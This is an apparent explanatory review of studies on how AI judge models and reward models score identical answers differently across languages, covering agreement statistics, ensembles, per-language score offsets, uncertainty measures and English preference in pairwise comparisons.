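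The result for lower-resource languages is harder to assess because the kappas with English can't be interpreted without each language's approval rate. A near-zero kappa for Telugu could mean that Llama rejected many Telugu answers for no consistent reason, or that it approved nearly everything in English.

### Combining several judges

GPT-4o was usually the most consistent judge by kappa, but it is expensive and requires sending data to an outside company. Fu and Liu therefore tried an ensemble that takes the majority verdict of Llama, Qwen and Aya.

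They compare the ensemble with the least consistent of the three judges, because a developer might unknowingly choose that one. On yes/no verdicts, the ensemble's kappa was 0.14 higher on average. For reading questions, for example, it was 0.32, compared with 0.07 for Llama. But the ensemble beat the best of the three judges in only two of ten comparisons (five tasks, each with yes/no verdicts and grades). It beat the average of the three, which is a fairer standard for a developer who doesn't know which judge to choose, in seven of ten. The abstract of Fu and Liu's November 2025 version no longer mentions the ensemble.

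Voting works when judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 10% of correct answers in Telugu. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them reject the same answer with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the ensemble wrongly rejects only 2.8%. If all three stumble over the same answers, perhaps because they have all seen too little Telugu, it still rejects 10%. And if each judge is wrong 60% of the time, independent voting makes matters worse, with an error rate of about 65%. No vote can remove an error that all the judges share, as with the panel in which every evaluator scores Swahili five points too low.

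Ensembles are also rare. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers, found widespread reliance on a single judge and listed only one paper that combined several judges' verdicts.

A cheaper idea is to have one judge check the same answer in several languages and take the majority verdict. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tried this with a small version of Qwen 2.5 on six sets of questions. Accuracy rose by about one point on four sets but fell sharply on the other two. On one set about cause and effect, it fell from 59% to 49%, which is no better than guessing because right and wrong answers were equally likely. If a judge is weak in most of the languages, its wrong verdicts in those languages can outvote a correct one.

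Fu and Lu had more success when they showed the judge its own conflicting verdicts, with the reasons it had given for each, and asked it to judge again. This raised accuracy on the cause-and-effect questions to 63%. It also helped stronger models, raising Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 85% to 89%. The method costs more because the judge has to translate and assess each answer several times. After the third round, the judge's verdicts became more consistent but less accurate.

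### Later tests with newer judges

The judges in Fu and Liu's study are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. Three papers from 2026 build on the study, though none repeats it exactly.

Mehrabi and colleagues also had AI judges grade mostly reference answers, using four open models and 27 languages. Two of the models, Aya and the largest Qwen 2.5, were also judges in Fu and Liu's study. Across about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5, they found that language accounted for 4% of the variation and the choice of judge for 9%. Within translation, language accounted for 33%, but this fell to 3% without the one dataset that contained translations by AI systems, whose quality differed between languages. The low figures may understate the effect of language, because average scores for question answering and reference translations were above 4.5 out of 5, which left little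 room for differences to show.

Their experiment also tested the effect of writing all instructions in English. Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32 for the same answers. A judge in Fu and Liu's test could therefore have been more or less consistent with other instructions.

Fu and Lu avoided one-sided answers by giving their judges equal numbers of right and wrong ones, but their kappas are still hard to interpret. On a set of story questions, GPT-4.1 was 94.6% accurate but had a kappa of 0.29. A judge that is wrong 5.4% of the time can give different verdicts in two languages in at most 10.8% of cases on average. With about half the verdicts positive, kappa should be at least 0.78. Fu and Lu may have calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right, in which case nearly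 all the entries would be "right" and the data would again be one-sided.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) is the clearest follow-up, and both researchers from the 2025 study worked on it. It used multiple-choice knowledge questions in 23 languages and presented each question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The wrong answer was the same in every language, and the instructions were in English. Jev, the model in the title, produces a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text, which makes it much cheaper to run than GPT-6.1. Accuracy in the table is the average of two rates, how often a model accepted correct answers and how often it rejected wrong ones.

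| Evaluator | Accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

Aya's raw agreement on the reading questions in 2025 was only about two points below GPT-6.1's agreement with English, yet their kappas are 0.30 and 0.95. Most of that difference comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. When the two are equally common, chance agreement is about 50%, so a judge with high raw agreement also gets a high kappa. The models have probably improved as well, but the questions also changed, so the two sets of results can't show by how much.

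GPT-6.1 comes close to treating languages equally on this task, but the task is narrow. Each question has one correct option and the judge sees all four, so the result may not extend to essays or business plans. The cheaper evaluators still have clear gaps between languages. The dataset classes both Albanian and Yoruba as lower-resource, but Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 96.8% of the time in Albanian and only 77.5% of the time in Yoruba.

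Liu and colleagues also found that in lower-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, while only 1.4% changed in the opposite direction. In most of the new mistakes, Jev approved a wrong answer, whereas Qwen more often rejected a correct one. Fu and Liu's original test contained no wrong answers, so it would have caught Qwen's mistakes but missed most of Jev's.

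## Scoring identical answers in 23 languages

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a study in which eight evaluators scored the same answers in 23 languages. They took pairs of answers to the same question and used the worse answer from each pair, whereas Fu and Liu used only correct answers. All eight evaluators gave the answers a higher average score in Hindi than in English. The paper has appeared under two titles, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* and *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*.

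### The answers and the evaluators

The English answers come from RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a better and a worse answer. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated them into the other languages with Google Translate, not with professional translators as Zhou and colleagues say. People then checked the translations and removed items that don't work in other languages, such as a request for rhymes with "moon". Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also read a sample of pairs and chose the better answer. After corrections, their choices matched the English labels 94% to 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the better answer is still better after translation. It doesn't show that a Hindi answer is exactly as good as its English original, and the evaluators saw translations in every language except English.

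Each evaluator scored 100 answers per language in each of four categories, about 9,200 in all. "Chat" has everyday requests, and "Chat-Hard" has trickier ones in which the worse answer can look attractive. "Reasoning" covers maths and programming. "Safety" mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a worse answer may be one that helps with a dangerous request or refuses a harmless one.

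Zhou and colleagues scored the worse answers because scores for those answers are more spread out. Good answers tend to score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a language gap to show. The averages therefore describe only how evaluators treat flawed work, and the results may differ for excellent work.

Four of the evaluators were judge models: Aya Expanse, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and M-Prometheus. Only M-Prometheus was trained to grade in many languages. The judges received a short request for a fair, absolute quality score from 1 to 5, with no criteria for each score. Zhou and colleagues translated this request along with the question and the answer. A judge's scores could therefore differ between languages partly because of the instructions, as Mehrabi and colleagues' results with translated instructions suggest.

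The other four were reward models: two from the developer Skywork (one built on Llama, one on Gemma), URM, and BTRM. Reward models take no instructions, so translated instructions can't explain the gaps in their scores.

### Which languages scored higher

The table shows average scores for some of the 23 languages. Reward models use different scales, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores to make them comparable, with 0 as the average.

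| Language | Judge models (1 to 5) | Reward models (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Zhou and colleagues report that judge models' scores shift by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. The gap from Italian to Hindi is 0.51, but Hindi scores well above every other language, and without it the gap is 0.31. Individual judges' scores vary more across languages than their average does. M-Prometheus had the widest range of the four judges, almost 0.7 points from Italian to Hindi, so its special training did not prevent the variation.

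Zhou and colleagues report that Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic get high scores, while Italian, French, Spanish and English get low ones. This is broadly right, but reward models and judges rank some languages differently. Reward models score Hebrew second highest. Judges rank it seventh overall, placing it near the top in Chat-Hard and joint last in Reasoning. Judges also score Italian lowest, while reward models place it in the middle.

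The evaluators also agree less with one another than the averages suggest. In an earlier conference poster, *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, the same researchers correlated each evaluator's language averages with those of every other evaluator. A correlation of 1 would mean that two evaluators favour the same languages in the same proportions. Across all categories, the correlations range from −0.04 to 0.77 and average about 0.31. In Chat-Hard they average 0.53, which the poster calls remarkably high. The July paper more cautiously claims agreement mainly on which languages score highest and lowest.

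Reward models score English and Greek 1.08 units apart, but the published figures appear to be rescaled so that one unit is the typical spread among a model's 92 averages (23 languages in four categories). Scores for single answers vary far more than these averages, so a better guide to the size of the gap is the share of variation in single scores that goes with language. This share ranges from 0.7% to 16.5% across the 16 combinations of reward model and category, and averages 4.4%. Mehrabi and colleagues found almost the same share, 4%, with different judges and texts. An answer's score depends mostly on the answer itself, but a 4% share can still matter a great deal for answers near a cut-off.

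### The correlation with training data

Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl as a stand-in for how much text in that language a model had seen, because nobody outside the companies knows the exact amount. The reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less web text. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was −0.58. Spearman's, which compares only the order of the languages, was −0.81, where −1 would mean that scores rose with every step down in web text.

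Both figures are for the reward models. The paper describes the association for the judges as weaker but gives no number. One of its summary tables lists "−0.58 to −0.81" for all eight evaluators, but these are two statistics for the four reward models, not a range across evaluators.

None of the 23 languages has as little text available as Yoruba or Telugu. Gureja and colleagues list all 23 as high- or mid-resource, with Hindi and Arabic as high, and Zhou and colleagues reuse that list. "Lower-resource" here means lower than English or French, and the trend may not extend to languages that the evaluators barely understand.

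Script may also affect the scores. The five languages with the highest reward-model scores (Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian) all use non-Latin scripts, while Indonesian, which uses Latin script, scored near the bottom despite being only mid-resource. But Chinese and Japanese also scored low, so script doesn't explain everything either, and 23 languages are too few to separate the effect of script cleanly from that of resource level.

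Zhou and colleagues later tested two newer judges on two categories.

| Judge | Category | Highest minus lowest language average | Spearman's correlation with web share | Gap in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 points | −0.58 | 19.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat-Hard | 0.55 points | −0.71 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 points | −0.68 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Chat-Hard | 0.71 points | −0.73 | 29.7 points |

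Hindi and Hebrew were among the top three languages in all four tests, and English was among the bottom three. A correlation with web text was measured for these two judges, so the pattern is not confined to reward models. It also doesn't fade steadily in newer models. On Safety, the range was 0.46 points for Qwen 2.5 and nearly three times that for Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers. The paper calls both judges "frontier" models, but they are older than GPT-6.1, which gave nearly the same verdicts in every language on Liu and colleagues' narrower multiple-choice test.

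### Ranking correctly, accepting unequally

Developers usually check an evaluator by measuring its paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. This check doesn't detect a constant shift like the one in the Hindi bakery plans, a problem that starts in training for reward models.

A reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and developers usually train it on pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard formula for the probability that answer *i* is preferable to answer *j*:

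P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 88% if the better answer scores 3 and the worse one 1, and also if they score 8 and 6. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding any fixed amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt does not change the training loss, the ranking or the paired accuracy.

A question in Hindi is a different prompt from the same question in English, so training on pairs of answers to the same prompt never compares the two languages. It doesn't penalise a model for scoring every Hindi answer five points higher. Training on human ratings would, because the model's score has to match the rating, not just rank two answers correctly. This explains how a language gap can remain after training. It doesn't explain why the gap favours Hindi, and it doesn't apply to judge models, which get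 their scale from written instructions.

Zhou and colleagues tested how the gaps affect decisions. For each evaluator and category, they set one cut-off at the median score across all languages, so that about half of all answers passed. For the reward models, the highest and lowest pass rates among the languages differed by 33.4 percentage points on average. Even among cases with paired accuracy above 95%, pass rates differed by up to 34 points.

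The main example is the Llama-based Skywork model, which accepted 23% of the Safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. It ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who looked only at the ranking figures would think the model was fairly reliable in both languages.

That model's English and Ukrainian scores are 44 points apart, although the paper gives 43 as the largest gap. The paper's figure is the Chat-Hard gap averaged over the four reward models (43.0, compared with 36.9 for Safety), so a single model can exceed it. The largest gap for a single model is at least 44 points and may be larger, since that model's scores could differ more between two other languages.

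One test question was why free speech leads to hate speech. A good answer challenges the premise, and a poor one accepts it. The Skywork model ranked the good answer higher in both English and Ukrainian. But it gave the poor answer −4.51 in English, which failed the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed. Any cut-off within that 8.08-point gap would accept the Ukrainian version and reject the English one.

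The paper doesn't state that cut-off, but it can hardly be the median. Zhou and colleagues report elsewhere that the same model's median Safety scores are −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so an answer scoring −4.51 would easily pass a cut-off near either median. The example probably uses a stricter cut-off or scores from a different calculation. It shows how one poor answer can get two verdicts, but it shouldn't be read as one of the answers behind the 23% and 67%.

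The size of an acceptance gap depends on where the cut-off lies. If scores in both languages followed bell curves of equal width, acceptance rates of 23% in English and 67% in Ukrainian would mean that Ukrainian scores averaged about 1.2 standard deviations higher. With the same shift and a cut-off so strict that only 1% of English answers pass, about 13% of Ukrainian answers would pass. The gap in percentage points would fall from 44 to 12, making the stricter cut-off look fairer, but a Ukrainian answer would go from about three times as likely to pass as an English one to about 13 times as likely.

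Zhou and colleagues somewhat overstate how well the evaluators rank answers. In their summary, they cite paired accuracy above 90%. BTRM does reach 90% to 98% on Chat in every language, but other evaluators don't. URM ranked 97% of Chat pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The usual check would have revealed a problem with URM in Hebrew, though a different one from the shift in scores.

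### Model uncertainty as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators score more generously in less familiar languages because a model applies a lower standard to an answer when it is uncertain about the language. To test this, they measured how unfamiliar a text is to a model using summed negative log-likelihood (NLL).

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ,

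NLL = −[ln P(*t*₁) + ln P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + ln P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)]

A token the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The total is therefore higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability.

Across the 23 languages, average NLL and average reward-model score had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, so less familiar languages tended to get higher scores. Averaging over all models and categories hides a good deal of disagreement, though. Across the 16 individual model-category combinations, the correlation averages 0.38. Nine of the 16 correlations are positive and statistically significant, but the one for the Gemma-based Skywork model on Reasoning is −0.66.

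Another problem with the measure is that the sum grows with the number of tokens, and models split Hebrew into many more tokens than English. For the Llama model underlying URM, the average NLL was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, a ratio of 2.6, while the average per token was almost the same (33.97 and 33.52). Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from token count. Zhou and colleagues defend the sum by arguing that unfamiliar text is both more surprising to the model and split into more tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens hides what they want to measure. But a reward model that simply gives higher scores to answers with more tokens would produce the same correlation without being uncertain.

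The per-token values are also implausibly high. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly at random among them would give ln(128,000) ≈ 11.8 per token, so a value of 33 is far worse than random guessing. Unless the paper uses an unusual unit, the calculation seems to include something other than a working language model's surprisal. The sums for the Gemma-based model are much lower, between 559 and 954, and they still correlate with its scores at 0.51.

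Measures that don't use token probabilities provide better support. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 judge each answer five times, giving reasons each time, and measured how much the five judgments differed in meaning. Languages in which the judgments differed more got higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. URM predicts five qualities of an answer, and the spread among those predictions also rose with the score (0.73). This may be partly arithmetic if the five predictions tend to move apart as scores rise.

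#### Why language still matters after the control

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether uncertainty accounts for the whole gap. They wrote the score of answer *i* in language *ℓ* as

score = *f*(*xᵢ*) + *β* · NLL + *b*(*ℓ*) + *ε*

Here *f*(*xᵢ*) is the score the answer's content deserves, *β* is how much each unit of NLL adds to the score, *b*(*ℓ*) is a fixed bonus or penalty for the language, and *ε* is random noise. If uncertainty, as measured by NLL, explained all the score differences between languages, *b*(*ℓ*) would be zero for every language.

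The researchers fitted three regressions for each reward model and category, predicting scores from negative log-likelihood (NLL) alone, from language alone, and from both. For the Llama-based Skywork model on Chat-Hard, NLL alone explained 1.4% of the variation and the two together explained 20.5%, so language added 19.1 points. For BTRM on Reasoning, NLL alone explained 21.9% and language added only 2.6 points. Language made a statistically significant difference in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category, all except URM on Safety.

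Averaged over all 16, language explains 4.4% of the variation by itself and adds 4.6 points to what NLL explains, so controlling for NLL removes none of the language effect. The uncertainty explanation therefore has less support than the paper's wording suggests, at least with this measure of uncertainty.

A second test compared answers within each language. If uncertainty inflates scores, the more surprising answers in a language should score higher. On Chat-Hard, the relationship between NLL and score is positive in all 23 languages for BTRM but negative in all 23 for URM. Yet across languages, URM's Chat-Hard scores rise with average NLL. URM therefore scores unfamiliar languages higher and unfamiliar answers within a language lower, which a single effect of uncertainty can't produce. The test is imperfect because a high NLL within one language may just mean a long answer.

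Zhou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is associated with the gap but does not fully explain it. These findings don't establish a cause, because languages with less web text also tend to have more tokens per sentence, different scripts and perhaps different translation quality, and a regression can't separate influences that nearly always occur together. A causal test would change only one of these influences. For example, researchers could train a reward model further on ordinary Hindi text, without any grades, and see whether its Hindi scores fall.

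### Missed flaws and native speakers

Other researchers have reported gaps in the opposite direction. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites three earlier studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give higher single scores in higher-resource languages. The findings may conflict because the studies tested answers of different quality. An evaluator that is worse at reading Hindi will miss some strengths of good answers and some flaws in bad ones, so its scores for both will drift towards the middle. It will therefore appear too harsh in Hindi when tested with correct answers, as in Fu and Liu's study, and too generous when tested with flawed ones.

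Several of Zhou and colleagues' results fit this account. The reward models' scores were most spread out in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7. Paired accuracy also fell in many of the generously scored languages. The Llama-based Skywork model ranked 99% of Chat pairs correctly in English, but 85% in Greek, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Raising all scores in a language equally would not have lowered its paired accuracy. The account also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most of Jev's additional mistakes in lower-resource languages were approvals of wrong answers. Comparing the language averages for the better answers too would help test it. If those were also highest in Hindi, the evaluators would be generous to Hindi in general.

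Zhou and colleagues had no human scores to show which language's scores were right. The idea that AI judges can be too lenient outside English came from an earlier comparison with native speakers' ratings. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 with English instructions to grade 7,373 texts in English and eight other languages. The texts were documents, continuations and summaries from an application that itself ran on GPT-4. Three native speakers also rated each text, scoring, for example, whether the language sounded right on a scale from 0 to 2.

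GPT-4 and the native speakers both gave the top score of 2 in most cases, but GPT-4 kept giving 2 when the native speakers disagreed with one another or gave lower scores. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, the native speakers disagreed in about 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never scored those below 2. The same happened in Japanese and Czech. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 in English, 0.83 in Chinese, 0.81 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese.

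Hada and colleagues also shuffled 10% of the words in some texts to see whether GPT-4 would lower its score for language quality. For documents written from a prompt, it never did so in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers note that word order may be more flexible in those languages, but the missed-flaws account would also predict this result.

Hada and colleagues' study can't measure a language gap directly, because the texts differed between languages. Most of the texts were also good, as the researchers acknowledge, so a judge that always gives a 2 would agree with people most of the time. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on ten Indian languages, again found that a GPT-4 evaluator typically scored single answers higher than human raters did, and that it agreed with them better when choosing between two answers.

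Comparisons with native speakers still reveal problems in languages with much less text than Hindi. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares judge models' ratings of language quality with those of native speakers in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. It reports a correlation of only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. The judges were small models trained mainly on Russian and English, so stronger ones might do better. But raising or lowering all the scores would not fix an evaluator whose scores are nearly unrelated to quality.

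### A separate offset for each language

Where a shift is the main problem, the simplest remedy is to subtract it. Zhou and colleagues calculated an offset for each language, the difference between its average score and the average over all languages:

*b̂*(*ℓ*) = *μ*(*ℓ*) − *μ*(all)

If Hindi answers score 4 points above the overall average, the correction subtracts 4 points from every Hindi score. Keeping the original scores and raising the Hindi cut-off by 4 points would produce the same decisions. The correction doesn't change which of two answers in the same language is preferred.

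With offsets, the average acceptance gap for the four reward models fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points.

| Category | Gap before | Gap after | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points | 55.2% |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 points | 13.0 points | 66.9% |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points | 56.9% |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points | 64.8% |
| All | 33.4 points | 11.6 points | 60.9% |

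The 60.9% is the average reduction across the 16 combinations of model and category. The reduction calculated from the two overall gaps is slightly larger, at 65%.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the correction removed 100% of the variation between language averages. Subtracting each language's average from its own scores would do this for any set of scores, so the result doesn't confirm, as they conclude, that one number per language captures those differences. The fall in the acceptance gap is real evidence, because equal averages don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. But they calculated the offsets from the same answers they used to measure the improvement, so the correction would probably help somewhat less on new answers.

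Offsets leave two kinds of difference between languages. The first is in how widely scores are spread. If English scores are more spread out than Persian ones, a strict cut-off will accept more English answers even when the averages match, and a lenient one will reject more of them. The second is that evaluators score particular answers differently in particular languages. A model might score one answer higher in Greek and another higher in Korean, and an offset can't correct this because it shifts every score in a language by the same amount. After the correction, 81.2% of the remaining variation came from answers that scored high or low in every language, and 18.8% depended on the combination of answer and language. The latter share ranged from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for the Gemma-based Skywork model.

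Still, much of the remaining 11.6-point gap may come from which answers happened to be in the test. Each language had only 100 answers per category, so a few that happen to suit Greek would raise its acceptance rate. Comparing only the highest and lowest of 23 languages selects those that chance raised or lowered most. A rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores and the 18.8% figure suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. A larger test might find that offsets work better at the median cut-off than these results suggest.

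The correction also depends on identifying the language of each text, which fails on text that mixes languages.

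## Choosing the better of two answers

Adjusting scores by a fixed amount for each language can't correct a wrong choice between two Hindi answers, because both scores shift equally. A reward model trained on such choices will learn any mistakes in them. Three experiments from 2026 tested how judge models choose in different languages. Two of them had conflicting results on whether judges favour English, probably because they compared different things.

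### The same pairs in English, Chinese and a mixture

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* uses LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions with two answers each, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. Of these items, 319 are meant to fool a judge, often with a worse answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. GPT-4.1 mini translated every item into Chinese, and also into Chinese with technical terms left in English, as many people write about software. It had instructions to preserve every mistake, because correcting the worse answer would spoil the comparison.

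Each of the four judges chose between the two answers in all three versions and in both orders, making six judgments per item. Each judge also compared the better English answer with its own Chinese translation twice per item, which brought the total to 13,408 judgments on 419 items. In the table, a tie counts as half right, and flips include changes to or from a tie.

| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixture | Flips, English to Chinese | Flips, English to mixture |
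|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

All four judges were most accurate in English. Accuracy fell by less than the flip rates because some flips turned wrong verdicts into right ones. Between English and Chinese, about 10% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Even on the 100 ordinary items, where the judges averaged 92.7% accuracy in English, 12.9% of their verdicts flipped in Chinese.

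### How many of the flips come from language

Nobody sent the same request twice in this experiment, so we don't know how often the judges would change their choice on an identical request, and we can't attribute all the flips to language. The judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word each time. This reduces variation between identical requests but doesn't remove it.

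In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini compare the same pairs of English answers ten times at temperature 0. On average, 7.9% of the runs went against the majority verdict, so two single runs would disagree between 8% and 16% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's 14.4% flip rate in Chinese is within that range. However, Yagubyan deliberately chose 29 pairs of almost equally good answers and may have varied their order between runs, so the model's verdicts probably vary less between runs on LLMBar.

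Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also repeated English comparisons at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with itself was 0.988 out of a perfect 1 on one benchmark and 0.915 on a harder one. If these figures are the share of verdicts that matched, its verdicts changed about 1% and 9% of the time, compared with the 11.1% flip rate in Chinese.

The direction of the flips is firmer evidence. Running the same request again should turn right verdicts into wrong ones about as often as the reverse. In Chinese, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right by 3.0 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the judge, and repeat variation can't explain that excess. Chance is also unlikely to explain it (p ≤ 0.011 for every judge), although the test treats the two orders of each item as independent, which makes the p-values somewhat too low.

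Bad translations could explain some of the excess, since no bilingual reader checked them. An automatic check flagged 19 items for problems such as lost text or changed numbers, and flip rates are only slightly lower without those items, at 9.1% to 13.8%. But the check can't detect that GPT-4.1 mini corrected a mistake, or that an instruction about English spelling makes little sense in Chinese.

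All four judges read the same translations, which allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose translation reversed which answer was better in 3.3% of the items. DeepSeek would then appear to lose

3.3% × (90.5% − 9.5%) ≈ 2.7 points

which is its entire drop in Chinese. GPT-4.1 mini would lose only 3.3% × (78.8% − 21.2%) ≈ 1.9 of its 6.0 points. Faulty translation could therefore account for the whole decline of the most accurate judge, but hardly for that of the least accurate one.

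The order of the answers affected verdicts about as much as their language did. Swapping two English answers changed the verdict in 12.1% of cases, averaged over the judges, while translating both into Chinese changed it in 12.7%. Swapping changed the verdict more often when the answers were in Chinese (14.9%) or in Chinese with English technical terms (18.1%). For Gemini, the rate rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in the mixed text.

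### An answer against its own translation

When judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, a tie was the right verdict, and they usually gave it.

| Judge | Tie | Chinese preferred | English preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 15.0% | 2.6% |

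Every judge that didn't always call a tie chose the Chinese answer more often than the English one, so a bias against Chinese answers doesn't explain these judges' lower accuracy in Chinese. The test is easy, though, because a judge can call a tie without weighing quality if it recognises that two answers have the same meaning, and the prompt instructed judges not to favour a language. The test also used only good answers, so it can't show whether flaws are easier to overlook in Chinese.

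### Fifteen languages without ties

*Fairness or Fluency?* made the choice harder by using answers with different content and not allowing ties. It took multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, professionally translated from English into 14 languages, and paired each correct option with a wrong one. Filtering left 11,478 questions in each language. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, had to reply "1" or "2", so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

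When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of text available in each language doesn't fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese. *Fairness or Fluency?* suggests that closeness to English may also matter. The ranking of the judges by accuracy was fairly similar across languages. In every language, the best open model was either the largest Qwen3 or Llama 3.3, and the worst was either the smaller Qwen3 or Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging.

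The gap between English and other languages was smallest in maths and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. That may be because a calculation stays much the same in translation, while a question about business law or social attitudes depends more on words and local context. The difference may also reflect how accurate the judges were in English. If a judge is 65% accurate on maths in English, it can lose at most 15 points before it reaches the 50% expected from guessing, while one that is 90% accurate on psychology can lose 40.

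These results measure knowledge as much as judgment. The judges had no reference answers, so to pick the right answer about economics in Yoruba, a judge had to understand Yoruba and know some economics. An education ministry that supplies a marking scheme might see smaller gaps between languages.

The experiment also translated the question and the answers separately. For most judges and languages, translating the answers reportedly lowered accuracy more than translating the question did. This finding is uncertain because the printed formulas use the label "question effect" for the case where the answers change language. If the calculations followed those formulas, translating the question was what lowered accuracy more.

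### Measuring a preference for English

In a further test, one answer was in English and the other in one of the 14 other languages, as when a scholarship committee compares an English essay with a Spanish one. A judge that favours English will do well when the English answer is correct and badly when it is wrong. *Fairness or Fluency?* therefore defines English preference as

accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

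Suppose a judge compares English and Hindi answers to 100 questions, once with the correct answer in English and once with it in Hindi. It picks the correct answer 90 times when that answer is in English, but only 70 times when it is in Hindi, so its English preference is 90 − 70 = 20 points. It chooses English in 90 + 30 = 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%, although the English answer is correct in only half. A judge with no preference would score 0, and one that always chose English would score 100.

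The measure also depends on how much the judge knows. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, and picks English with probability *e* when it doesn't know, then

English preference = (1 − *k*)(2*e* − 1)

The judge in the example might reliably identify the right answer 60% of the time and, when it has to guess, choose English three times out of four. Its preference for English would then be 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.20, or 20 points. If it identified the right answer 90% of the time and guessed the same way, the preference would be only 5 points. A larger preference for English over Yoruba than over French could therefore mean that the judge guesses more often with Yoruba, not that its guesses are more biased.

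When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer in most comparisons. When the question was in the non-English language, Aya Expanse still almost always preferred the English answer, while M-Prometheus almost always preferred the non-English one. Prometheus's preference depended on which non-English language was used.

M-Prometheus seems to favour whichever answer is in the same language as the question. This was a mistake here, because the prompt included an instruction to ignore the language of the answers. It would be reasonable in ordinary use, where someone who asks in Hindi usually wants a reply in Hindi. Asking in the other language didn't always reduce accuracy. With Portuguese or French, every judge did better when the question was in that language too.

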